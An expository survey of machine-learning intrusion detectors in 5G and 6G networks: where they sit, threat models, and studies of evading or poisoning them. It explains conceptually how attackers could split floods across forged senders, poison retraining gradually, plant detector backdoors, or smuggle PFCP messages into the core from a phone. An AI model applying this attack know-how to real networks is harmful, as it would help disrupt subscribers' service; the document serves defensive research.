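# Machine learning for intrusion detection in 5G and beyond-5G networks: evasion, data poisoning and defences

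## How 5G networks work and where learned intrusion detectors sit

An intrusion detection system monitors a network for signs of attack and raises an alert when it finds them. Traditional systems compare traffic with rules that engineers write by hand. For a learned detector, engineers instead fit a model to recorded traffic, and the model then scores new traffic. The case for learned detectors in 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, rests mostly on the volume and variety of traffic. Manca, Scano and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAGE-5GC* that hand-written rules struggle to monitor the central part of a 5G network because its traffic is so heavy and changeable.

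Using a learned detector also exposes the network to new kinds of attack. An attacker can disguise malicious traffic so that the detector passes it (evasion) or corrupt the data the detector learns from (poisoning). The difficulty of either attack depends heavily on where the detector sits in the network and which measurements it receives.

### One phone's data, from radio to internet

When a phone opens a web page, it first sends data by radio to a base station, called a gNodeB or gNB in 5G. The base stations make up the radio access network, which connects to the core. *Examining Machine Learning for 5G and Beyond through an Adversarial Lens* (Usama, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes the core as a cloud-native network that stores the subscriber databases and hosts the functions that run the system. These functions are programs that an operator can move between data centres.

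Before a phone can load a web page, it has to exchange signalling with the network. It first registers with the Access and Mobility Management Function (AMF), which admits it to the network and tracks its location. The phone then asks for a data connection, called a PDU session, which the Session Management Function (SMF) sets up, changes when necessary and ends. Once the session is set up, the phone's packets travel from the base station to the User Plane Function (UPF), which forwards them to the internet and passes the replies back. The AMF and SMF never handle the web page itself. Their signalling is called the control plane, and the subscriber's own traffic is called the user plane.

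The SMF uses the Packet Forwarding Control Protocol (PFCP), over a link called N4, to instruct the UPF how to handle each session's packets. PFCP messages create, modify and delete sessions, and they carry rules such as "forward" or "drop", which makes the protocol an attractive target. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes two kinds of flooding attack on PFCP. In one, false modification messages set the rule to "drop", so the phone loses its data connection while its radio link to the core stays up. In the other, deletion messages disconnect phones from active sessions.

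One physical network can serve different kinds of customers through slices, which are virtual networks on shared equipment. The three common service types are enhanced mobile broadband (eMBB), for video and other heavy traffic; ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC), for vehicles and factory robots; and massive machine-type communication (mMTC), for large numbers of simple devices such as smart meters. The slice limits the choice of detector. In *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey of 128 studies, Hussain, Bilal and colleagues (2026) report that the trip to a distant cloud detector takes 80 to 120 milliseconds, while vehicle messages and remote surgery allow only 1 to 10 milliseconds end to end. Slicing was still uncommon when Romero and Suyama (2025) reviewed the field in *Towards Network Data Analytics in 5G Systems and Beyond*; they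 cite a forecast in an Ericsson study that most enterprises would begin trials by 2026.

An operator can shorten the path that traffic takes by putting computing equipment, and often a UPF, at edge sites close to the base stations. A factory's traffic can then stay inside the factory, but this also means that a detector in the central data centre cannot inspect it.

Two further components matter because they are already well suited to hosting learned models. The Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) sits in the core, collects data from the other functions and sends statistics or predictions to those that subscribe. *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* (Shafiei Ardestani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes its two logical parts, one that trains models and another that runs them and delivers the results.

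The other place for a learned detector is the radio network. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026) describes older designs in which proprietary interfaces tied an operator to one manufacturer's radio and processing equipment. Open RAN splits the base station into parts with open interfaces and adds two software controllers, the near-real-time and non-real-time RAN Intelligent Controllers (RICs). Both run applications from different vendors, called xApps on the near-real-time RIC and rApps on the non-real-time RIC. A detector can be one of these applications, running alongside other vendors' software.

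### What a detector can read, and where

A detector at the UPF can read flow records, each of which summarises the packets in one exchange between two endpoints as numbers such as duration, volume and packet rate. Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues built a reporting service for such records into two open-source 5G cores. The service adds each packet's size and direction to a running total for its addresses, ports and session, and sends the totals to the NWDAF every few seconds. These records expose scanning, floods and infected phones that contact many strangers. They don't show the signalling that set up the session, and a total over three seconds loses the order and spacing of the packets.

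Core signalling exposes a different set of attacks. A storm of registration requests is visible at the AMF, and a flood of session requests is visible at the SMF or on N4. Hussain and colleagues point out that a detector which inspects only packet headers, and does not parse mobile signalling, misses a storm from a fleet of hijacked sensors. Under *UE related analytics*, a clause of 3GPP's international mobile standards, the AMF can also supply a device's locations and model code, so that a meter which moves unlike others of its model stands out. The same clause can leave a detector with blind spots unrelated to its machine-learning model, because the NWDAF skips subscribers who have not given consent where local law requires it, and operators may collect data from only a sample of devices to limit load.

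Radio measurements come from the base stations and include signal quality, failed links, handovers between cells, and the ratio of connection attempts to completed connections. They can show jamming or a burst of connection requests that never reaches the core, but they show almost nothing about a packet's destination on the internet or the application that sent it.

Encryption limits what a detector can read at each of these points. Most web traffic is encrypted between the phone's application and the remote server, so a detector at the UPF cannot search its contents for known malicious code. Sizes, times, addresses and ports remain visible, and flow features consist largely of these. Encryption on the radio link normally ends at the base station, but the phone's signalling to the AMF is protected separately, and the base station forwards it without reading it. Operators can also encrypt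 the links between functions inside the core. A wiretap on such a link then yields little beyond message sizes and timing, so the detector needs reports from the functions at either end. Research detectors that use fields inside PFCP messages therefore work only where those fields are readable.

### Signature rules, supervised classifiers and anomaly detectors

A signature rule describes a known attack, such as a message with a particular malformed field. It takes little computation to run, and an analyst can see at once why it fired, but it misses attacks its author did not foresee.

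A supervised classifier learns from examples labelled benign or malicious. Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues used a random forest, which classifies by a vote among many decision trees. Such a model can combine many weak signs that no engineer would think to write into a rule, but it needs many labelled attacks and tends to recognise attacks that resemble those in its training data.

Anomaly detectors train on normal traffic and flag departures from it, so they don't need labelled attacks. Manca and colleagues favour them for the core for this reason, since comprehensive labels rarely exist there. The methods measure departure differently. A histogram method scores a sample by how rare each of its values is. Nearest-neighbour methods measure its distance from the closest training samples. An isolation forest counts the random cuts needed to separate it from the rest, with fewer cuts indicating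 a larger departure. Principal component analysis compresses the sample along the main directions in which normal traffic varies, reconstructs it, and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

The last step is the same in all of these. Manca and colleagues write F for the function that turns a packet *p* into a list of numbers, D for the detector that turns the list into a score, and τ for a threshold. The detector raises an alert when D(F(*p*)) exceeds τ. A high score does not prove an attack, because a software update or a crowded stadium can also produce traffic that was absent from the training data.

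### A flood, from packets to alert

In the simplest PFCP attack, an attacker floods the UPF with requests to establish sessions until it has no capacity left for real ones. Each request is well formed, so a rule that looks for malformed messages finds nothing, and the sign of the attack is the high rate of requests. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

1. **Packets.** A capture point on N4 copies the messages from one apparent SMF to one UPF.
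2. **Features.** Software groups the messages into one flow and computes, for each second, the number of establishment requests, the average gap between them and their share of all messages.
3. **Score.** In normal traffic the flow carries 20 requests a second, with a standard deviation of 5. A very simple anomaly detector scores each second by its distance from that average, in standard deviations. A flood of 400 requests a second scores (400 − 20) / 5 = 76.
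4. **Threshold.** The operator has set τ at 4, so any rate above 40 crosses it.
5. **Alert.** The detector reports the flow, the time and the score to an analyst or to another network function.

The choice of threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks. After a local power cut, thousands of phones may reconnect together and push the rate to 45, which scores 5 and sets off a false alarm. Raising τ to 6 prevents that alarm but also misses a slow flood of 48 requests a second. A fixed rate limit would work just as well as this toy detector; learning becomes worthwhile when the signs of attack lie in combinations of many features.

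The Release 18 NWDAF specification, published by ETSI, the European standards institute, lets a network function subscribe to "abnormal behaviour" reports and set a threshold for each kind of exception. The NWDAF notifies the function when the exception level crosses that threshold. If a device is suspected of taking part in a distributed denial-of-service attack, which many devices launch together, 3GPP's table of responses allows the SMF to release the device's session and make it wait before opening another. This response suits a hijacked phone but would do little against false PFCP messages, whose sender needs access to the core network's own links.

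Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues built the whole detection and response loop on a testbed with simulated phones. One phone scanned 20 servers for open web proxies, as an infected device might. The UPF reported its flows every one, three or five seconds. The NWDAF built a graph of who had contacted whom, computed how many others each address was linked to and how central it was, and passed those features to the random forest. When the forest flagged the phone, the SMF cut its session. Over 20 runs at each setting, the phone was cut off faster when the reporting interval was shorter, and most of the delay came from waiting for enough data for the model to recognise the pattern.

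This shows that the components work together. The evaluation measured delay and processor load, but not the share of attacks caught or of benign users wrongly disconnected. The training data also has a confound. The malicious examples came from CTU-13, a public collection of botnet traffic from outside mobile networks, and the benign ones came from scripts on the simulated phones, so a forest could do well by telling the two sources apart.

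### Evasion and poisoning in one example each

Usama and colleagues distinguish evasion from poisoning by when the attack happens. Evasion happens at test time, when the trained model is classifying traffic, and poisoning happens during training.

In the earlier example of a flood of 400 requests a second, an attacker can evade detection by forging sender addresses so that the requests seem to come from twelve different SMFs, each sending about 33 a second. Each flow then scores 2.7, below the threshold of 4, but the UPF still receives all 400 requests a second and runs out of capacity. This is evasion because the attacker changes the traffic without altering the model. A detector that also counted requests per UPF would detect the flood, so the choice of features matters as much as the choice of algorithm.

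Poisoning changes what the detector classes as normal and leaves the eventual attack unchanged. Suppose the operator retrains the detector every month on recent traffic that raised no alert. The attacker sends bursts small enough to pass for several months, until the average in the training data has risen to 60 requests a second and the standard deviation to 40. A flood of 200 requests a second, which would have scored 36 before the poisoning, now scores 3.5 and passes.

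How much of this an attacker could do depends on their access. Manca and colleagues assume an attacker who can inject or forge PFCP traffic and observe the detector's scores. That is a lot of access, and not every attacker will have it.

### What beyond-5G designs change

"Beyond 5G" covers both later releases of the 5G standards and research on the sixth generation. Hussain and colleagues summarise much of the research as a four-step loop: sense, detect, mitigate and learn. Compressed models at edge sites make the decision, software controllers act on it across the network, and the models retrain continuously. Their survey sets out a reference design, and its 6G performance figures are industry targets.

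Each part of the loop makes errors more harmful. Today, an analyst can usually look at an alert before anyone loses service. A URLLC slice leaves no time for this review, so a false alarm may interrupt a machine, and a missed attack goes unanswered. Training at many edge sites creates more places where corrupted data can enter, and some of those sites run third-party applications next to the path of user traffic.

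The third change is model sharing, which the standards already support. In federated learning, many parties train one model together while their data stay where they are. 3GPP's *Federated Learning among Multiple NWDAFs* sets this up between analytics functions (NWDAFs) in different areas. In ETSI's text, each client NWDAF trains on its local data and sends its model information to a server NWDAF, which combines the contributions into a global model and returns it to the clients for the next round. One area can thus benefit from attacks seen in another, but it can also receive a corrupted update, and the exchange includes no raw data that anyone could inspect. Romero and Suyama date this form of sharing to Release 18 and report work in Release 19 on a "vertical" form, in which the parties hold different kinds of data instead of the same kind about different subscribers.

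### What operators actually run

The standards have advanced furthest. Romero and Suyama report that the NWDAF had one use in Release 15, slice load, and 23 in Release 19. Release 16 added analytics for abnormal device behaviour and Release 19 added analytics for signalling storms; 3GPP's *TS 29.552* (2025) includes procedures for both. 3GPP's *TR 33.738* (2023) covers anomalous network functions and cyber-attack detection as study items. For Release 20, delegates have proposed analytics for abnormal user traffic in two drafts, neither of which is agreed text. The first, submitted to 3GPP (2026) in January, defines such traffic to include denial-of-service traffic, unexpected bursts and unusual numbers of malformed packets. The companion draft for 3GPP (2026) lists the SMF and UPF among the functions that could receive the results.

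The specification for these reports fixes what a subscriber may request and what it receives, but leaves the method of analysis to the supplier, so a product that uses fixed limits and no machine learning could send the same reports. ETSI's text mentions training a classifier of abnormal behaviour only in a note, as something the data "could help" with.

Commercial NWDAFs exist. Huawei, a vendor, claims in a white paper hosted by GSMA (2026), the operators' trade association, that versions with AI are in commercial use in multiple countries. Their stated purpose is to help operators earn money from the quality of their service. Oracle's product manual, *OCNWDAF Analytics*, lists abnormal device behaviour but specifies only unexpected location, not floods. "Anomaly detection" can also refer to reliability rather than security, as in Oracle's account to RCR Wireless, where it means avoiding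 failures of network functions.

There is even less evidence from operators themselves. The telecoms blog 3G4G reports that operators are investing heavily in machine learning to identify abnormal behaviour, and Manca and colleagues write that 5G cores are increasingly adopting such detectors. Neither source identifies a working system or gives measured results from one, and the experiments in *SAGE-5GC* use a dataset. Romero and Suyama examined 23 research studies of the NWDAF in detail, most of them built on open-source cores. They found that none of the most widely used open-source projects had yet included an NWDAF in its official release.

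There is therefore some public evidence of commercial NWDAFs, but very little of learned attack detection in live 5G networks. Operators may still use it, since they have good reason to keep their defences quiet and can buy security products that sit entirely outside the NWDAF and its standards. An operator unsure whether it already owns a learned detector can ask its supplier which exceptions the product reports and whether a fitted model or a fixed limit sets the exception level.

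## Who could attack the detector, and what they can see and change

A threat model describes the attacker a test represents: what they want, what they know about the detector, whether they can see its outputs, and what they can change. Without one, if a test reports that a detector missed 40 per cent of altered floods, readers can't tell whether the attacker was an engineer with a copy of the model or a stranger with a phone.

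The toy PFCP detector described earlier retrains every month on traffic that raised no alert. One possible attacker wants to exhaust the UPF before anyone reacts. They have guessed that the detector counts requests per sender, but they don't know the threshold or the training data, and they never see a score or an alert. They can send PFCP messages under forged addresses, but they can't open the operator's stored data.

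Most of this describes evasion, but the same attacker can also poison the detector because the operator retrains it monthly. A threat model that leaves out how the operator retrains would miss this.

A threat model should specify the attacker's goal just as carefully, because some attackers may want to cause false alarms. If the SMF disconnects every phone that the detector flags, an attacker who can make a competitor's phones look infected can disconnect them.

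### White, grey, black and no box

Research papers usually label attackers by their knowledge of the detector and access to it. A white-box attacker knows the model and all its features, and can calculate which change to a sample would lower its score most. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but can submit samples and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as some of the features or the type of algorithm. A no-box attacker can't query the detector but has its training data, and can use it to build a substitute model to test attacks on. Papers use these labels inconsistently, so two "black-box" results may not be comparable.

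*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) examines what an attacker would need for each assumption to hold. It considers an organisation's network in which the attacker already controls at least one machine and wants to stay unnoticed.

White-box knowledge of the detector is very hard to obtain there. The detector runs on a machine that few other devices can contact, and an intruder who reached it would still have to read the model's code, which a commercial product may hide. An intruder who had taken over the detector could also achieve their goals in more direct ways than disguising traffic.

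It is much easier for an attacker to learn which features the detector uses. Network detectors all read packets or summaries of packets, so an expert can guess many of the features, and Apruzzese and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to know nothing about them. Guessing is probably easier in 5G, because 3GPP's public specifications list data that the NWDAF can collect.

Even black-box access is hard for an attacker to get and use. Each trial query is suspicious traffic that other defences may catch, so a careful attacker has to spread the queries over days or weeks. The detector also sends its answers to the administrator's console, not to the attacker. To see them, the attacker must break into the console or its logs, buy the same commercial product and experiment on their own copy, or, if the system blocks traffic automatically, watch whether their traffic gets through.

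Automatic blocking in a 5G network can reveal the detector's verdicts to subscribers. In the loop that Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues built, the SMF cut the session of a phone that the detector flagged, so the phone's owner could infer the verdict from the lost connection. This signal is poor, since connections drop for other reasons and each trial may use up a subscription. Still, an operator who automates the response gives every subscriber some form of this signal. Delaying the response by a random interval would make the verdict harder to infer but slow the defence.

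A no-box attacker needs the training data. An operator that trains its own detector normally keeps the data on a protected machine, and a vendor keeps its data outside the operator's network. Breaking into the vendor is unlikely to succeed, but it could expose every customer. If the detector was trained on a public dataset, the attacker can download that dataset.

The 2021 paper also distinguishes attacks by where the attacker makes the change. In many experiments, the researchers work in feature space, meaning they directly alter the numbers that the detector reads. A real attacker normally has to work in traffic space, altering the packets and accepting whatever numbers result. For example, lengthening a flow's duration takes one edit in feature space, but in traffic space the attacker has to rewrite the malicious program so that it pauses between packets, and the pauses change other features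 too.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the most realistic attacker alters real traffic, knows some of the detector's features, gets no feedback from it and has no access to its training data. They surveyed attacks published up to March 2021, and few assumed such an attacker. They judged realism by reasoning about how organisations protect their systems, not by taking measurements, and some 5G designs give attackers access that they consider rare.

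### An attacker with only a phone

Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Networks*, define a "myopic" attacker, who suits mobile networks and is more limited than any of the "box" attackers. This attacker owns and fully controls one or more phones with valid subscriptions. They know some of the features, perhaps from technical reports, but not the model or the training data. They see neither the model's output nor the decision that a network function bases on it, because that decision also depends on other users and on the state of the network. They can therefore only guess which changes to make.

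Guessing can work because the attacker needs only a change they can afford, not the smallest one that works, and adding phones is cheap. In *Wild Networks*, the attacker aims to hurt the operator. 5G service contracts often set quality targets with penalties, so even an attacker who degrades their own connection may cost the operator money.

No operator's machine-learning system was available for research, so the team rebuilt six published designs using public datasets. They altered the raw data in ways a phone's owner could cause, recomputed the features, and compared the models' performance before and after. All six models perform network management functions rather than intrusion detection.

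| Function of the model | What the attacker changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a slice from flow records | Extra packets and junk bytes from six devices | Large loss of performance on three devices' flows, small loss on the other three |
| Predicting radio channel quality from other measurements | Signal strength, packet counts or byte counts | False signal strength cut accuracy markedly; packets or bytes alone had no effect, but both together did |
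| Predicting channel quality from past reports | One false report a minute for ten minutes | Errors accumulated, although false reports made up about 1% of the data |
| Recognising how a radio signal encodes data | Random noise on 10%, 20% or 40% of the measurements | Strong noise defeated both models; the deep network suffered more than the random forest |
| Dividing transmission power among phones | The position that one or two phones reported | With one false position, the attacker's phone gained about 3% in spectral efficiency (data carried per unit of spectrum) and others in its cell lost 3% to 20% |
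| Choosing a slice from the network's own indicators | Day and hour of use | No attack succeeded |

The first model, a random forest, is the most similar to an intrusion detector. It uses flow records from CTU-13, the non-mobile traffic dataset mentioned earlier. The six devices made up about 5 per cent of the hosts in that network. Apruzzese and colleagues also retrained the model on the altered flows, and performance for the whole network began to fall once they had replaced at least half of the six devices' flows. Defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a model on its own softened outputs, did not help. The experiment shows that a phone's owner can change flow features enough to mislead a model, but it gives no evasion rate for a detector because nobody in it was trying to hide an attack.

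In the power-allocation case, the model gave the correct output for a false position, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the attack. An earlier attack on the same model, which used black-box access and control of all 20 phones, cut spectral efficiency by up to 20 per cent. One phone with a false position did about as much damage to its worst-hit neighbour.

The sixth model resisted because its decisive inputs, such as the delay that a service tolerates, come from the network, not the phone. For detectors too, a feature that the attacker can't set is more useful than its accuracy on clean data suggests. In the second case, removing the attacked features stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, and so did adversarial training, which means training on altered samples labelled with their correct answers. Both defences required the team to know in advance what the attacker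 would change.

The 2021 and 2022 papers share a lead author but differ about poisoning. The 2021 paper calls it unfeasible to poison a regularly retrained detector without read access to its training data, because attackers can't know whether their samples were included. *Wild Networks*, the 2022 paper, also assumes that attackers don't know this, but it assumes that their samples are included. Attackers therefore can't be sure that poisoning will work, though it may still be worth trying with a few cheap subscriptions. Whether it is feasible against a particular detector depends on how the operator chooses and labels new training data.

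### Five attackers to plan for

The table below applies these questions to five positions that an attacker could hold in or around a 5G network.

| Attacker | Access needed | What they can see | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber device | A valid subscription and control of the phone | Their own connection, including whether the network cuts it | Yes, by reshaping their own traffic or reports | Only if the operator retrains on live traffic and accepts theirs as normal |
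| Intruder inside the core | A foothold on a core function, or a way to send messages on an internal link | Signalling at that point; the detector's scores only after a further break-in | Yes, by reshaping or forging signalling | If that signalling enters retraining, or the intruder reaches stored data |
| Malicious Open RAN app | The operator installs the app, or the attacker takes over one already installed | Whatever data the controller shares with it | Yes, if it can rewrite measurements that the detector reads | If those measurements also enter training |
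| Compromised federated participant | Control of one party that trains the shared model | The shared model and that party's own data | Easier to prepare, but someone must still send the traffic | Yes, through the updates it submits |
| Tampered data supplier | Control of a dataset, a threat feed or its labels before training | The data supplied | Not alone | Yes, if the developer trains on the data |

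The federated participant has access that Apruzzese and colleagues treat as very rare in their 2021 ranking. By design, every client receives the combined model and contributes to its training, so a compromised client can practise on a copy and influence training directly. The malicious app also weakens the ranking's reason for placing pure feature-space attacks among the least realistic, which is that the attacker would have to take over the component that computes the features. An app with permission to write to a shared store of radio measurements may be able to change those numbers without taking over anything.

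*Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (2026) describes poisoning as especially difficult to detect in 6G, where training data come from many sources of uneven quality, some of which may be untrustworthy. Attackers in different positions can also work together. A data supplier could plant a backdoor that makes the detector miss attacks carrying a chosen pattern, and a subscriber could later send traffic with that pattern. Tests that consider one attacker position at a time would miss this combination.

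### How far an outsider can reach into the core

Whether an outsider could inject PFCP messages, as Manca and colleagues assume, depends on how well operators isolate the links inside the core.

In *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the software at the receiving end of those links. They used AI agents to search seven open-source 4G and 5G cores, and reported 84 previously unknown flaws in how the programs handle PFCP and GTP-C, a signalling protocol of the 4G core. Developers have confirmed 83 of them. The flaws arise because the programs accept messages from other core functions without proper checks, on the old assumption that no outsider could send one. Of the 47 flaws in PFCP handling, 37 were in the UPF.

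The study considers two ways an attacker could reach the core's internal functions. An operator that runs its core in the cloud may misconfigure it and expose an internal interface to the internet. The owner of an ordinary phone with a valid SIM can also hide control messages inside the phone's own data traffic, and a core with weak filtering at its boundary will deliver them to its internal functions. Lin and colleagues confirmed that the phone route was feasible against five of the seven open-source cores. They also tried their attacks on two commercial 5G cores. An attack that redirects a subscriber's outgoing traffic worked on both, and two others that interrupt service worked on one.

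An operator therefore can't safely assume that its internal links are out of reach, but the study doesn't measure how many live networks are exposed. Its threat model assumes that the attacker knows the addresses of core functions. The commercial work included a reproduction in a vendor's laboratory under default settings, and an operator may filter more strictly. In Help Net Security's *An AI tool found 84 flaws in 5G network software*, co-author Ziyu Lin calls the three commercial cases a small sample and "supporting evidence rather than a conclusion". The same article reports that developers had patched 58 of the confirmed flaws, while 23 with public vulnerability numbers still had no fix.

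This makes an attacker who can send PFCP messages plausible enough to include in tests of a detector on N4. An attacker who can also read the detector's scores remains much less likely, because smuggling in a message from a phone doesn't give access to the administrator's console. The redirection flaw also needs only a few messages, so its use would be hard to detect from request rates. Lin and colleagues recommend that functions inside the core authenticate one another, and that operators separate them and audit their cloud settings. Those measures would reduce the number of people who could try to evade the detector.

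### Malicious requests to intent-based networks

Some 6G designs would give attackers another way in. In intent-based networking, an operator states a desired outcome and software translates it into network settings. Help Net Security's *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* describes research from the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs in which an attacker with a stolen access key hides harmful requests among routine ones.

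The researchers wrote 1,100 requests, partly with a language model, and tested whether learned detectors could find the malicious ones. Filtering by 88 telltale words caught about 10 per cent of them. A supervised classifier that read up to six consecutive requests caught between three-quarters and 96 per cent of the sequences that contained a malicious request, depending on how the attacker spaced the requests. An anomaly detector beat every other method on three of the four spacings, but missed about a third of the malicious sequences when requests came at a steady pace.

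These figures describe an artificial dataset, and the team did not apply the requests to a working network. The threat to a traffic detector is indirect. In one of the invented requests, the attacker replaces a rule that drops traffic and logs it fully with one that still drops the traffic but keeps only limited logs. An attacker who can reduce logging may deprive a detector of data without disguising any packets. *Enhancing Secure Intent-Based Networking with an Agentic AI* (2026), from the EU project MARE, lists the same threat and recommends strong authentication and records that tie each request to a verified identity. Authentication alone would not stop an attacker who has stolen a valid key.

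### Would a real intruder bother?

Security practitioners have long doubted that anyone outside a laboratory attacks machine learning in the ways that researchers study. The best-known statement of this view is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). White-box attackers use gradients to predict how a model's output will respond to a small change in each input. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. They then examined about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been unable to classify with confidence in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and in a small sample of the rest the team found tricks that had been known for decades.

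Their explanation is that attackers choose whatever works for the least money and effort. They also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the skill and time an attack takes.

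*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that simple, blind changes to traffic are a more practical threat to network detectors than gradient-based attacks. Outsiders can't read a deployed model's gradients, and because the features depend on one another, a calculated change is hard to carry out in real packets.

Attackers have broken into telecoms companies with methods that require no knowledge of a learned detector. According to TelecomTV's *Security agencies team up for Salt Typhoon warning*, Salt Typhoon, a group that Western governments link to the Chinese state, broke into at least nine US operators. The joint government advisory *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (IC3, 2025), which covers activity that partly overlaps with the group's, describes intruders who used trusted connections to move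 between networks and modified routers to keep their access. Digital Watch's *Salt Typhoon espionage campaign revealed through global cybersecurity advisory* adds that they exploited unpatched devices at the edge of networks.

However, it doesn't show how such a group would behave if it faced a learned detector. The absence of recorded incidents is also weaker evidence than it looks, since an attacker who evades a detector leaves no alert for anyone to report. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues write, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

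By contrast, *Wild Networks* argues that critical infrastructure must undergo such tests before deployment, because an incident would already have caused harm. Several operators told the researchers that the attacks in the six case studies were feasible. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) gives a different reply, that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best. This would probably take more trials, and each trial against a network detector risks discovery, but a detector is not necessarily safe just because attackers can't access the model's internals.

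Regular retraining can both hinder and help an attacker. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is least practical against detectors that keep changing, because a method that worked last month may fail today. In *Wild Networks*, however, regular retraining is what lets six phones influence the model.

Neither side bases its case on a documented evasion or poisoning of a learned detector in a mobile network. The sceptics' examples come from phishing and spam, and those of *Wild Networks* come from experiments on public data. The two sides also agree more than their titles suggest, and Giovanni Apruzzese is the first author on both. The myopic attacker guesses without computing gradients, much as the sceptics expect real attackers to do. A tester with limited time can therefore start with blind changes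 to real traffic from a subscriber's phone, then try forged signalling from inside the core without feedback. White-box tests, which estimate the worst case, come after these unless the design already gives outsiders access to the model, as federated learning does, in which case they should come first.

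## Measuring the detector before any attack

A detector tested on disguised attack traffic also needs to be tested on the same traffic undisguised. Suppose it misses 45 of 100 disguised floods. If it caught all 100 without the disguise, the disguise works well. If it already missed 40 without the disguise, the disguise added only five misses, and the main problem is the detector itself.

A very good baseline score can also mislead. In a laboratory recording, every attack may come from the same machine, and a classifier can score almost perfectly by learning that machine's address. A tester who then changes packet timing will see no drop in recall (the share of attacks caught) and may call the detector robust. A real attacker has a different address and might evade the detector without disguising the attack.

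### What the public datasets contain

Operators rarely share live traffic, because it could expose their subscribers' private data and the network's weaknesses. Researchers therefore use recordings from test networks, or recordings unrelated to mobile networks. *5G-NIDD* (Samarakoon, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset and lists known faults in older, general-purpose ones. The table below draws on that list.

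| Dataset | How its makers produced it | What it contains | What it cannot show about 5G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | Phones and attacking computers on a university test network, August 2022 | 1,215,890 flows; five kinds of denial of service, three kinds of port scan | Attacks on core signalling |
| PFCP dataset | An emulated 5G core with a virtual phone and base station, from October 2022 | 7,199 flows with 83 features; four kinds of PFCP flood | Real subscriber load, or how one kind of attack varies between sessions |
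| NetsLab-5GORAN-IDD | A physical Open RAN testbed in Dublin | Flow records and radio measurements for benign traffic and five families of attack | Core signalling, or other sites and equipment |
| NSL-KDD | Records selected from a 1999 competition set, which came from simulated traffic | Denial of service, probing, privilege escalation | Anything mobile, or modern attacks that leave few traces |
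| UNSW-NB15 | A commercial traffic generator | Denial of service, backdoors, exploits, scans, worms | Anything mobile; the attacks are synthetic |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Packets captured on a laboratory network and converted to two-way flows | Denial of service, infiltration, database attacks, password guessing | Anything mobile; many records are redundant |
| CICIoT2023 | Attacks on a laboratory of internet-connected devices | 46 features per record | Mobile signalling and radio conditions |

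To make 5G-NIDD, Samarakoon and colleagues connected phones and attacking computers to two small base stations in Oulu, Finland. The phones streamed video and browsed the web while the attackers flooded or scanned a server at the network's edge. The radio link was real 5G, but the network ran in "non-standalone" mode, which connects 5G base stations to a 4G core. The team also removed the mobile network's tunnelling headers before computing the flows. The resulting dataset is a useful record of what a phone can do to a server, but it looks much like ordinary internet traffic.

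The *5GC PFCP Intrusion Detection Dataset* covers the link between SMF and UPF, which 5G-NIDD leaves out. Its documentation describes the attacker as a malicious insider who impersonates an SMF. Only 1,439 of its flows are benign, which is very few for measuring false alarms.

Smaller datasets cover other parts of the core. Wehbe's *5G flow-based datasets* records six attacks on the web protocol that core functions use to communicate. The *5G Core GTP-U Attack Dataset* covers the tunnels that carry subscriber traffic, with 30 emulated phones and three emulated base stations. Both emulate the radio network in software, so neither contains real interference or a real crowd of users.

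Despite these datasets, studies of "5G" detectors still use the general ones. For example, Ndlovu and Chizengwe (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Distributed 5G Security*, trained three cooperating agents, one each for the radio network, the edge and the core, and tested them on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. Accuracy on unaltered data was 96.94 per cent on NSL-KDD and 85.15 per cent on UNSW-NB15. A white-box attack in feature space lowered accuracy by 50 and 45 percentage points respectively. Corrupting some of the agents lowered it by 12 points on NSL-KDD but by less than 3 on UNSW-NB15.

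The experiment is informative about cooperating agents but provides little evidence about 5G, because neither dataset contains radio measurements or messages from a mobile core, whatever the agents are called. The design was the same for both datasets, so the gap between the two poisoning results also suggests how much such results depend on the choice of dataset.

### Shortcuts and leaks

A shortcut is a pattern that separates benign from malicious samples in a dataset but is unrelated to the attack. Leakage occurs when a model learns in training from information it would not have in deployment, often from the test data. Both inflate the detector's score. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that an evaluation should explain what activity a detector recognises and why, and not just report its score. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*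 (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls, including shortcuts and leakage, and found at least three in every paper.

Addresses are the most obvious shortcut. Samarakoon and colleagues removed IP addresses and ports from 5G-NIDD before training because these alone would identify the attacks. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* reports source and destination addresses among the most influential features of its PFCP classifier. That classifier caught every attack in the test set, which the paper attributes to the small dataset. The addresses may also have helped, since the attacks came from one rogue SMF.

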